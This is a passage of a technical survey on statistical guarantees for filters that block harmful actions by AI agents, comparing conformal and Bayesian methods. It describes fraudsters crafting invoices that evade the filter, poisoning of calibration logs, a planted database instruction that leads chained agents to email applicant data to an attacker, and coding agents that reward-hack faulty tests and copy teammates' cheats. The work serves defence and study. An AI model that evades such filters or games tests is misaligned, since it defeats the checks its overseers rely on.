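Their own certificate requires that the chance of passing each milestone never rises above its tested value, whatever has happened before. The tests do not check this condition. The certificate also depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If each failed attempt at a milestone sends the agent back to the start, the test record limits the risk to 1% for 169 such attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, that limit holds for only ten.

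The link is more credible when a developer can compute it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) modify a language model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the modified model, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. They can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Relying on a few ordinary tests can be very misleading. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, but to 74% of them at least once when asked each one 10,000 times. The method gives an estimate rather than an upper limit, and it works on only one request at a time. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

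Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across requests instead. They measure how likely each test request is to produce the unwanted behaviour, fit a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extend it to much larger numbers of requests, assuming that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. In tests on misuse, the forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A tenfold error is tolerable for deciding where to test next, but a company that accepts a risk of at most one in a million would want to know if the risk was really one in 100,000.

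### Conformal risk control as a posterior average

The two schools agree on more than clean records. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) derives the conformal rule from a Bayesian starting point. Bayesian quadrature estimates the area under an unknown curve by putting a prior on possible curves and updating it with the heights observed at a few points.

The curve plots the possible losses of a new case, arranged from lowest to highest along a line of length 1. The area under the curve is the expected loss. The 500 logged losses give the curve's height at 500 points, but the positions of those points along the line are unknown.

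Since the curve never falls, its height between two neighbouring points is at most the height of the point on the right. After the last point, it is at most 1, the highest possible loss. If $u_i$ is the width of the $i$th gap and $\ell_{(i)}$ is the $i$th smallest loss, with $\ell_{(501)} = 1$, the area is at most $\sum_i u_i\,\ell_{(i)}$. Because this bound uses the worst case, it requires no prior for the curve.

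The widths are random, but their distribution is known. For i.i.d. cases with continuous losses, the 500 positions are uniformly random, so the gaps behave like the 501 pieces of a stick broken at 500 random points. Statisticians call this a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1. (For losses that take only a few values, the same calculation errs on the cautious side.) If $U_i$ are the random widths, the upper bound on the expected loss is the random quantity

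$$L^+ = \sum_{i=1}^{501} U_i\,\ell_{(i)}, \qquad\text{with average}\qquad \mathbb{E}[L^+] = \frac{\ell_1+\dots+\ell_{500}+1}{501}.$$

The mean of $L^+$ equals the left-hand side of the conformal rule, because each piece has an average length of 1/501. Conformal risk control therefore chooses the loosest threshold at which this mean is within the budget. Snell and Griffiths instead require $L^+$ itself to be within the budget with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

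The whole distribution of $L^+$ shows how likely it is to exceed a budget, which the mean alone does not. If a threshold lets through nine harmful cases in the office log, the mean of $L^+$ is 1.996%, just within a 2% budget, but $L^+$ has a 46% chance of exceeding 2%. A company that wants 90% confidence that $L^+$ is within the budget can allow at most five harmful cases.

The exact binomial bound of Bates and colleagues also permits five, because both methods give the same upper limit. For a loss of 0 or 1 with $k$ harmful cases, $L^+$ is the total length of $k+1$ pieces, which has a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $500-k$. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) gives the percentiles of this distribution as the classical upper limits. For the clean record, the mean is 1/501 and the 95th percentile is 0.597%. The Bayesian derivation therefore gives the classical limit a new interpretation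 but leaves the office filter's threshold unchanged.

Snell and Griffiths describe their bound as valid for any sufficiently expressive prior. This is true only in a restricted sense, because they use the order of the losses, but not their values, to describe the gap widths. Suppose the company was 90% sure before the tests that the risk was exactly 1%, and spread the remaining 10% evenly over risks from 0 to 100%. After 500 clean tests, Bayes' rule still gives a 97% probability that the risk is 1%, although the bound suggests at least a 95% probability that it is below 0.6%. $L^+$ therefore can't replace the posterior of a company with strong prior beliefs.

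The published version of *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* compares three methods over 10,000 trials per experiment. At most 5% of trials should produce a threshold whose true risk exceeds the budget.

| Experiment | Result | Conformal risk control | Bates and colleagues, Hoeffding version | Snell and Griffiths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated losses, 10 cases | Trials over budget | 21.20% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
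| Simulated intervals, 200 cases | Trials over budget | 46.19% | 0.0% | 3.42% |
| | Average interval length | 7.99 | 14.29 | 9.50 |
| Labelling objects in photographs, 1,000 cases | Trials over budget | 45.05% | 0.0% | 5.43% |
| | Average number of labels | 2.92 | 3.57 | 3.04 |

Conformal risk control performs here as its theorem guarantees, since the theorem limits only the average over trials. The comparison with Bates and colleagues is less fair, because it uses their loose Hoeffding bound, which they present only for illustration. In the interval experiment, each loss is 0 or 1, so their exact binomial bound would have matched Snell and Griffiths' method. The photograph experiment, which has losses between 0 and 1, is better evidence that the new method adds something, although the result slightly missed the 5% target.

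This link between posterior probability and long-run success requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the log. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) extends the method to covariate shift by multiplying each random piece by its case's likelihood-ratio weight and rescaling. In the paper's experiments, the unweighted posterior missed its target more often as the calibration set grew, because the extra data narrowed it around the risk under the wrong distribution. The paper also bounds the true risk when the weights are only estimates, and the bound includes a term for changes in the chance of harm given the input.

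### A Bayesian score inside a conformal wrapper

A company can combine the two approaches, because the conformal rule accepts any score, including a Bayesian estimate of harm. The company fits its theories to older data, freezes the posterior, computes the estimate for each of the 500 logged proposals, and sets the threshold by counting harmful cases as usual.

Freezing the posterior matters because, as *Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* (2026) explains, a fixed posterior defines one score function that treats logged and new cases alike. The alternative is to update the posterior for every possible outcome of the new case. *Uncertainty Quantification for Quantum Fidelity Estimation* (2026) describes how to do this with less computation by reweighting existing posterior samples.

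If the model is good, the combination should let more actions through. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) reviews a theorem by Hoff that, in certain statistical models, using the Bayesian predictive density as the score gives the smallest prediction sets on average over the prior, among methods with at least the same coverage.

A wrong model invalidates the Bayesian bound on each individual payment, but not the conformal limit on average loss, which holds as long as the cases are exchangeable. For example, the timetable theory from the previous section puts the risk of every payment to a changed account number at 2% when it is really 20%. These payments make up 1% of proposals, so they add only 0.2 percentage points to the average loss. A filter that limits average loss to 1% could let all of them through.

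The company can also keep the Bayesian harm cutoff $C$ and use $\min\{\hat\lambda, C\}$ as its threshold, with the highest estimate in the plausible set as the score. The conformal guarantee still holds because this threshold is never above $\hat\lambda$, and the Bayesian guarantee also holds if one of the theories is right and has enough prior weight. This seems the best use of both methods, though it blocks every action that either method would block. The smallest budget the conformal certificate can support is still 1/501.

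CORA, the phone-agent filter, already has a similar structure, though its harm estimate is not Bayesian. Feng and colleagues train the Guardian with extra weight on harmful actions so that it misses fewer of them. A Guardian score of 0.9 therefore may not mean a 90% chance of harm, and the conformal threshold does not require it to.

### Comparisons on the same data

No published study appears to have tested a conformal filter and a Bayesian one on the same agent data. The closest data come from the milestone record that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed, but that record covers what an agent can do rather than what a filter lets through.

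*ConformalGuard* (2026) compares conformal calibration on phishing emails with raw thresholds and two standard ways of recalibrating scores. With one of its scoring models, conformal calibration cut false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails. The comparison includes no Bayesian filter, and the guarantee limits wrongly flagged emails instead of harm. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) uses agent tasks, but neither of the methods it compares is Bayesian. It finds that accepting an answer when enough of an agent's ten runs agree performs about as well as a conformal threshold on the same measure of agreement.

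*Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (2024) tested both approaches on medical images. The Bayesian prediction sets missed their coverage target, and a conformal wrapper around the same Bayesian estimates corrected this. The result supports combining the two approaches, but the test did not involve agent actions or very rare harm.

Comparing the two filters directly in the exploding bandit would take few resources. Both could use its exact posterior to score actions, and past episodes could serve as calibration cases. The filters would then differ only in how they set the cutoff. Researchers could compare how many explosions each filter allows and how much reward it earns, both when the theories include the true one and when they don't.

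## Deployment with attackers and with agents that influence one another

Suppose a fraudster works out how to write fake invoices that receive low scores from the office agent's filter. Payments on these invoices make up 10% of the agent's proposals, and the filter lets all of them through. The other 90% of proposals resemble the log. If the company set its threshold by conformal risk control with a 2% budget, the average loss can now reach

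$$0.1\times 100\% + 0.9\times 2\% = 11.8\%.$$

The guarantee fails because the next action is no longer exchangeable with the logged ones. The high-probability version also fails, since it applies only to the distribution that produced the log. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* uses a standard bound for such cases, under which the average loss exceeds its budget by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. An attacker who supplies 10% of proposals changes the distribution by at most 0.1, so with a 2% budget the bound is 12%, and this fraudster nearly reaches it. Harm can approach the attacked share of traffic, and the attacker has much influence over that share.

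### The same fraudster against the other three methods

Reweighting the log doesn't help if the fakes look ordinary. Suppose the fraudster copies a kind of invoice that makes up 10% of the log and has never been harmful. This kind now makes up 19% of proposals (9 percentage points genuine and 10 fake), so its likelihood-ratio weight is 1.9. More than half of these invoices are fraudulent, but the log contains no harmful examples of this kind to reweight. If the fakes look like nothing in the log, their true weight is infinite and the exact rule blocks them, but an attacker can search for inputs whose estimated weight is too low.

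The adaptive filter's long-run bound holds even if the attacker watches the threshold and chooses each proposal accordingly. But a fully open filter allows 21 harmful executions in a row, and the attacker can choose when to use them and make each one a large payment. With a 2% budget and a step size of 0.05, the filter then needs about 1,000 harmless steps to reopen fully. The attacker can shorten this wait by sending harmless emails that prompt harmless proposals, because the update counts these like any others.

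If the posterior is exact and the true theory stays in the plausible set, the cautious Bayesian filter's bound holds for every possible invoice. The fraudster could therefore try a million versions without finding one that the filter allows and whose true chance of harm exceeds the cutoff.

However, the true theory must also describe the fraudster's behavior. Suppose a fraud campaign has a 1% chance of starting before each payment of a certain kind, and that 90% of these payments are fraudulent once it has started and none are before then. As long as no fraud has been discovered, the risk that the next payment is fraudulent is about 1% under this theory. If no other plausible theory gives a higher risk, a filter with a 5% cutoff allows the payment. The first fraud discovered raises the estimate to 90%, and the filter blocks the next payment. The guarantee holds throughout, even though at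 least one fraudulent payment gets through, because a 1% risk is within the cutoff.

A fraudster who has already picked a date is harder to guard against, because the theory that the attack will come on that date needs its own prior weight. If the company gives enough weight to a theory for every possible date, then every day one of those theories predicts an attack that day, and the filter blocks all such payments.

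When a neural network estimates the posterior, an attacker or the agent itself can again search for inputs whose risk the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem because neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and they ask how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Suppose the network wrongly gives a low risk estimate to one dangerous invoice in 1,000. Someone who can test independent versions on a copy of the network has a 63% chance of finding such an error within 1,000 tries, and a 95% chance within 3,000. An error rate measured on ordinary invoices is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on invoices selected this way.

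### Separate thresholds under attack and shift

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* reports the most extensive tests of a conformal action filter under these conditions. The filter sets a separate threshold for each role that a field in a tool call can have. Rahman and colleagues froze the thresholds and tested them in eight new conditions, with different attacks or language models. The limit on violated target fields, such as recipients and payment accounts, was 2%. They compared the filter with their own simplified versions of three security systems, CaMeL, FIDES and PACT, which they don't present as full reproductions.

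| Filter | New conditions within the limit | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Harmless fields changed or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 39.7% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Whole-call blocking, modelled on CaMeL | Not reported | 1.0% | 22.0% | 44.8% |
| Trust labels, modelled on FIDES | 48% | 2.1% | 22.2% | 30.4% |
| Fixed threshold, modelled on PACT | 61% | 2.1% | 27.2% | 6.6% |
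| Conformal, one limit for all fields | Not reported | 6.0% | 27.4% | 16.4% |
| Conformal, separate limit for each role | 100% | 0.0% | 9.9% | 30.6% |

The first column of results averages 20 random repetitions. The 100% is observed compliance, as Rahman and colleagues acknowledge, because the thresholds came from different conditions. It also came at a price, since the agent completed about a third as many tasks as with the PACT-like threshold. (The completion figures assume that the filter rejects every flagged call. Restoring trusted values instead narrows the gap to 25.2% against 32.3%.)

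Separating the roles explains the 100% compliance better than the conformal calculation does. Fixed thresholds for each role, without the conformal correction, also achieved 100%, while a conformal filter with a single threshold achieved 57.5%. After recalibration on data from the new conditions, compliance was 97.5% for the conformal role thresholds and 89.4% for the fixed ones. Recalibration probably lowered compliance because the frozen thresholds were stricter than necessary. A conformal rule loosens the filter until it has used up the budget, and its guarantee holds only on average, so some repetitions can exceed the limit.

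In another test, Rahman and colleagues calibrated on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks and tested on the fourth, which had different tools. With each group held out in turn for six models, this gave 24 combinations. The conformal role thresholds kept the violation rate within the 2% limit in all 24, with a maximum of 1.5%. The fixed role thresholds stayed within the limit in 19, the PACT-like threshold in 14 and the single conformal threshold in 12.

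Their adaptive attacker chose the hardest to detect of several successful injections, all of kinds absent from the calibration data. It violated between 3.6% and 6.5% of target fields under the PACT-like threshold, and none under the conformal role thresholds. This attacker was still fairly weak. It couldn't touch the calibration data or the model's weights, and Rahman and colleagues excluded attacks that optimise the wording mathematically. The tests also replayed recorded runs, so the attacker couldn't respond to a blocked call by trying something else.

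A more worrying test removed the attacker's exact value from the text the agent had read. The score measures how closely a field resembles untrusted text, so it lost most of its signal. The chance that it ranked a violated field above a harmless one fell from 76% to 39%, which is worse than guessing. The PACT-like threshold, frozen before the change, then let through violations in 4.8% of target fields on average and 60% in the worst case. The conformal role thresholds kept the rate at 0.04%, but only after recalibration on the new attacks, which a company can't do before it has seen them. The two results therefore aren't directly comparable. The conformal thresholds also changed or blocked 84% of harmless fields.

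### A limit on the share of attacks that get through

One certificate does survive an increase in the number of attacks. It is the one, mentioned earlier, that a company calibrates only on attacked fields. If $\pi$ is the share of a role's fields that are under attack, and $V_{\text{att}}$ is the share of those attacked fields that are both violated and allowed, the role's overall violation rate is

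$$V = \pi\, V_{\text{att}}.$$

This certificate limits $V_{\text{att}}$, whereas an ordinary certificate limits $V$, which rises with $\pi$. The proof compares a new attack with the logged attacks and does not depend on how often attacks occur, so the limit is the same whether attackers send one invoice a year or a hundred a day.

For the office agent, we can treat the 25 harmful actions in the log as the attacks. The smallest limit they support on the probability of letting an attack through is 1/26, or 3.8%. At a 10% limit, the threshold may let through one of the 25, which sets it at 0.37, compared with 0.65 under the ordinary rule with a 2% budget. If attacks grow to half of all proposals, the stricter threshold keeps the average loss to at most 5%. The ordinary threshold lets through an attack with probability 10/26, so its average loss would be about 19%.

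This doesn't stop the fraudster with the low-scoring invoices. For the guarantee to hold, new attacks have to be exchangeable with old ones, and the fraudster designed the invoices to differ from those in the log.

### Guarantees against small changes to an input

Adversarially robust conformal prediction deals with attackers who alter an input to disguise it, as long as the change is small. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Gendler and colleagues showed that ordinary conformal prediction fails under such attacks and proposed a remedy.

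The idea is to score the worst input the attacker could have started from. Suppose an attacker takes a proposal $x$ and changes it by at most a distance $r$, which turns it into $\tilde x$. The filter receives only $\tilde x$, so it uses the highest score $s$ of any input within that distance:

$$\bar s(\tilde x) = \max_{x' \text{ within } r \text{ of } \tilde x} s(x').$$

The original proposal is one of these inputs, so $s(x) \le \bar s(\tilde x)$. If the filter allows the disguised proposal, then $\bar s(\tilde x) \le \lambda$, and the same threshold would have allowed the original. So if the disguise doesn't make a harmless action harmful, it can't raise the loss, and the average loss stays within the budget. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) calls any score with a provable worst-case bound of this kind a conservative score.

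For a large neural network, this maximum is usually too hard to compute. Randomised smoothing gets around the problem by adding random noise to the input, which limits how much a small change can affect the filter's average behaviour. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the filter keeps the average loss under attack within $\alpha$ if the company calibrates it on clean data to the smaller budget

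$$\alpha' = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) - r/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The noise must be fresh each time. If it is fixed, an adversary can break the guarantee, as *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) points out.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) measures the downside of this caution. Its method, ProxC, decides whether to trust an image classifier's answer when the image may have been altered. The share of all images on which ProxC approves an answer changed by an attack must be at most 5%. A standard smoothing certificate runs the classifier 2,000 times per image, while ProxC runs it 51 times. The next table gives results for a ResNet-50 classifier with $\sigma = 0.5$. An attack of size 0.14 could change one colour value of one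 pixel by 36 levels out of 255, or spread a smaller change over many pixels.

| Attack size $r$ | Budget on clean data, $\alpha'$ | Approved by the standard certificate | Approved by ProxC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 78.8% | 72.9% |
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 64.9% | 46.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 54.7% | 29.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.08% | 45.5% | None |

The last row shows the conformal minimum again. A budget of 0.08% requires about 1,200 calibration images, but Zargarbashi and colleagues used between 200 and 500. A variant that tests each calibration image with 20,000 noise samples avoids this problem. With a larger classifier, it approved 38.9% of images at size 0.75.

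The results for text are more relevant to an office agent, and much less encouraging. Zargarbashi and colleagues let the attacker insert tokens (words or parts of words) into news articles that a model sorts by topic. ProxC approved 70.7% of answers when it had to allow for one inserted token, but only 4.5% when it had to allow for five. The standard certificate's approval rate fell from 89.3% to 14.6%. An attacker who writes a whole email can insert far more than five tokens.

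The theorem also requires the clean inputs to be exchangeable with the calibration data, so the attacker must not control which clean inputs arrive. This assumption is reasonable if the attacker can only alter documents that would have reached the agent anyway. A fraudster who sends extra invoices violates it, even without disguising them.

### Poisoned calibration data

An attacker may find it easier to corrupt the log. Suppose the attacker gets the reviewer to record the $k$ lowest-scoring harmful actions as harmless. Under a 2% budget, the ordinary rule then lets through nine actions recorded as harmful plus the $k$ mislabeled ones, so the average loss becomes $(10+k)/501$. Five false labels raise it from about 2% to about 3%.

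Adding genuine but harmless cases is less effective, because it takes about 50 of them to allow one more harmful case. But a stranger who can email the agent may find this easier than deceiving a reviewer.

If the company can name a maximum number of false labels, it can protect the average by counting that many extra harmful cases. Allowing for five false labels would reduce the permitted number of harmful cases from nine to four. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) develops guarantees against altered calibration data and combines them with protection against altered inputs.

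Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, also aim to protect individual decisions from an attacker who can insert, delete or relabel cases. They divide the calibration set into parts using a fixed function of each input. Each part produces its own prediction set, and the final set contains an answer only if enough parts include it. One poisoned case can affect only one part, so it cannot remove an answer that more parts include than the threshold requires.

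They tested this on small photographs with 1,000 calibration images, 22 parts and a 10% error level. With four poisoned calibration images, they could guarantee for more than 93% of the prediction sets that the attacker couldn't remove an answer. The average set was no larger than usual. Poisoned training data was much harder to defend against, and with four poisoned training images the guarantee covered just over 34% of the sets. Poisoned training data is less serious for a certificate on the average, because that certificate holds even when the score is bad. The exception is when the attacker knows the calibration cases and trains the score to look good on them.

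Dividing the log into parts requires more cases when the error level $\alpha$ is small, because each part needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ cases. At a 2% level, 22 parts need 1,078 cases, but the office log has enough cases for only ten parts of 50. The voting rule would then require nine votes out of ten, so even a unanimous answer would withstand only one poisoned case.

### Rules that make no statistical promise

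Information-flow rules restrict what untrusted text can influence, regardless of how likely an attack is. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a leading example, CaMeL. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a program listing the steps to take. A second model reads emails, invoices and web pages but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks security policies before every tool call.

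The resulting guarantee is called control-flow integrity. Text in an invoice can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step to the program. If the user asks for a summary of an invoice, no wording in the invoice can cause a payment. The guarantee doesn't require a calibration set, an assumption of exchangeability or an estimate of how common attacks are.

But if the user asks the agent to pay the invoice, a program that copies the account number from it satisfies control-flow integrity and still pays the fraudster. A policy that accepts only accounts from an approved list would prevent this, but would also block payments to every supplier that has really changed banks. The company would again have to decide how much fraud to risk for how much convenience, but a hard rule has no limit on risk that the company could adjust.

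*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the guarantee can fail when protected agents work together. In its example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The coordinator gets the data from a database agent, but an attacker has planted an instruction in the database. Both agents treat the instruction as untrusted data. The coordinator then passes the summary, with the instruction in it, to a notification agent, which treats the coordinator's request as coming from its user. The notification agent therefore also emails the applicants' details to the attacker, even though each agent followed its own rules.

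Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. Under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted data source has at least one possible request that lets untrusted text shape an agent's plan. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and its interpreter keeps all tool output out of the instructions.

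The multi-CaMeL tests covered five language models, with 949 attacked tasks each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. One model, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack without any protection, so the attacks were not very strong. By itself, zero successful attacks in 949 tasks would only support an upper limit of a few tenths of a percent on the attack success rate. The argument for multi-CaMeL is based on its design, and the tests mainly check that the program implements the design correctly. The tests used no security policies, so they don't show how well multi-CaMeL would stop an attack that puts a false account number in a payment the user requested.

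The protection makes the agents less useful. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

The two approaches complement each other. As the limit for a role approaches zero, the conformal filter in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* becomes a fixed rule that blocks every field its score flags, though it still depends on the score to detect untrusted influence. A company could use information-flow rules for harms that no request should cause, such as emailing passwords, and keep statistical limits for cases like changed bank details, where untrusted text is sometimes correct.

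### When agents copy one another

Even without an attacker, agents can undermine a certificate by changing one another's behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When agents using this model worked alone, 7% cheated.

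In teams, the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A filter calibrated on agents working alone would receive very different proposals once one cheat had succeeded. If agents in the office copied a forbidden shortcut in the same way, and the share of harmful proposals rose from 5% to 50%, the average loss would rise from 2% to about 19%, just as it does when attacks become more common. This would happen even if each harmful proposal were no harder to detect than before.

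Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see its six neighbours' latest code. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first of two problems, when honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, so episodes from the first round are not exchangeable with those from the fourth. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

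How agents respond to seeing an accepted cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see one. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and studied only programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates may not apply to payments.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an OpenAI agent that used exploits other agents had suggested on a message board. It cautions that agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem by controlling what each agent sees.

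Blocking a harmful action may not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. An action filter could have the same problem if other agents can see what it blocked. Approving a harmful action could do more damage, because agents copied an identical cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted. Vaid leaves open whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

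A company can restore exchangeability by treating each team as one case, provided new teams resemble the old ones. The loss is then the share of a team's proposals that are both executed and harmful. This method needs much more data. Vaid's 12 networks produced 9,167 agent sessions, but they count as only 12 cases, which can't support a budget below 1/13, or 7.7%.

The adaptive bound needs no such correction, since it holds for any sequence of outcomes. But if 256 agents all act before the first outcome arrives, the filter can let through about 250 more harmful actions than with immediate feedback. The Bayesian bound also allows for dependence, because each theory can assign probabilities to whole histories. But one of the theories with prior weight must correctly describe how agents copy each other, including how they react to the filter's decisions.
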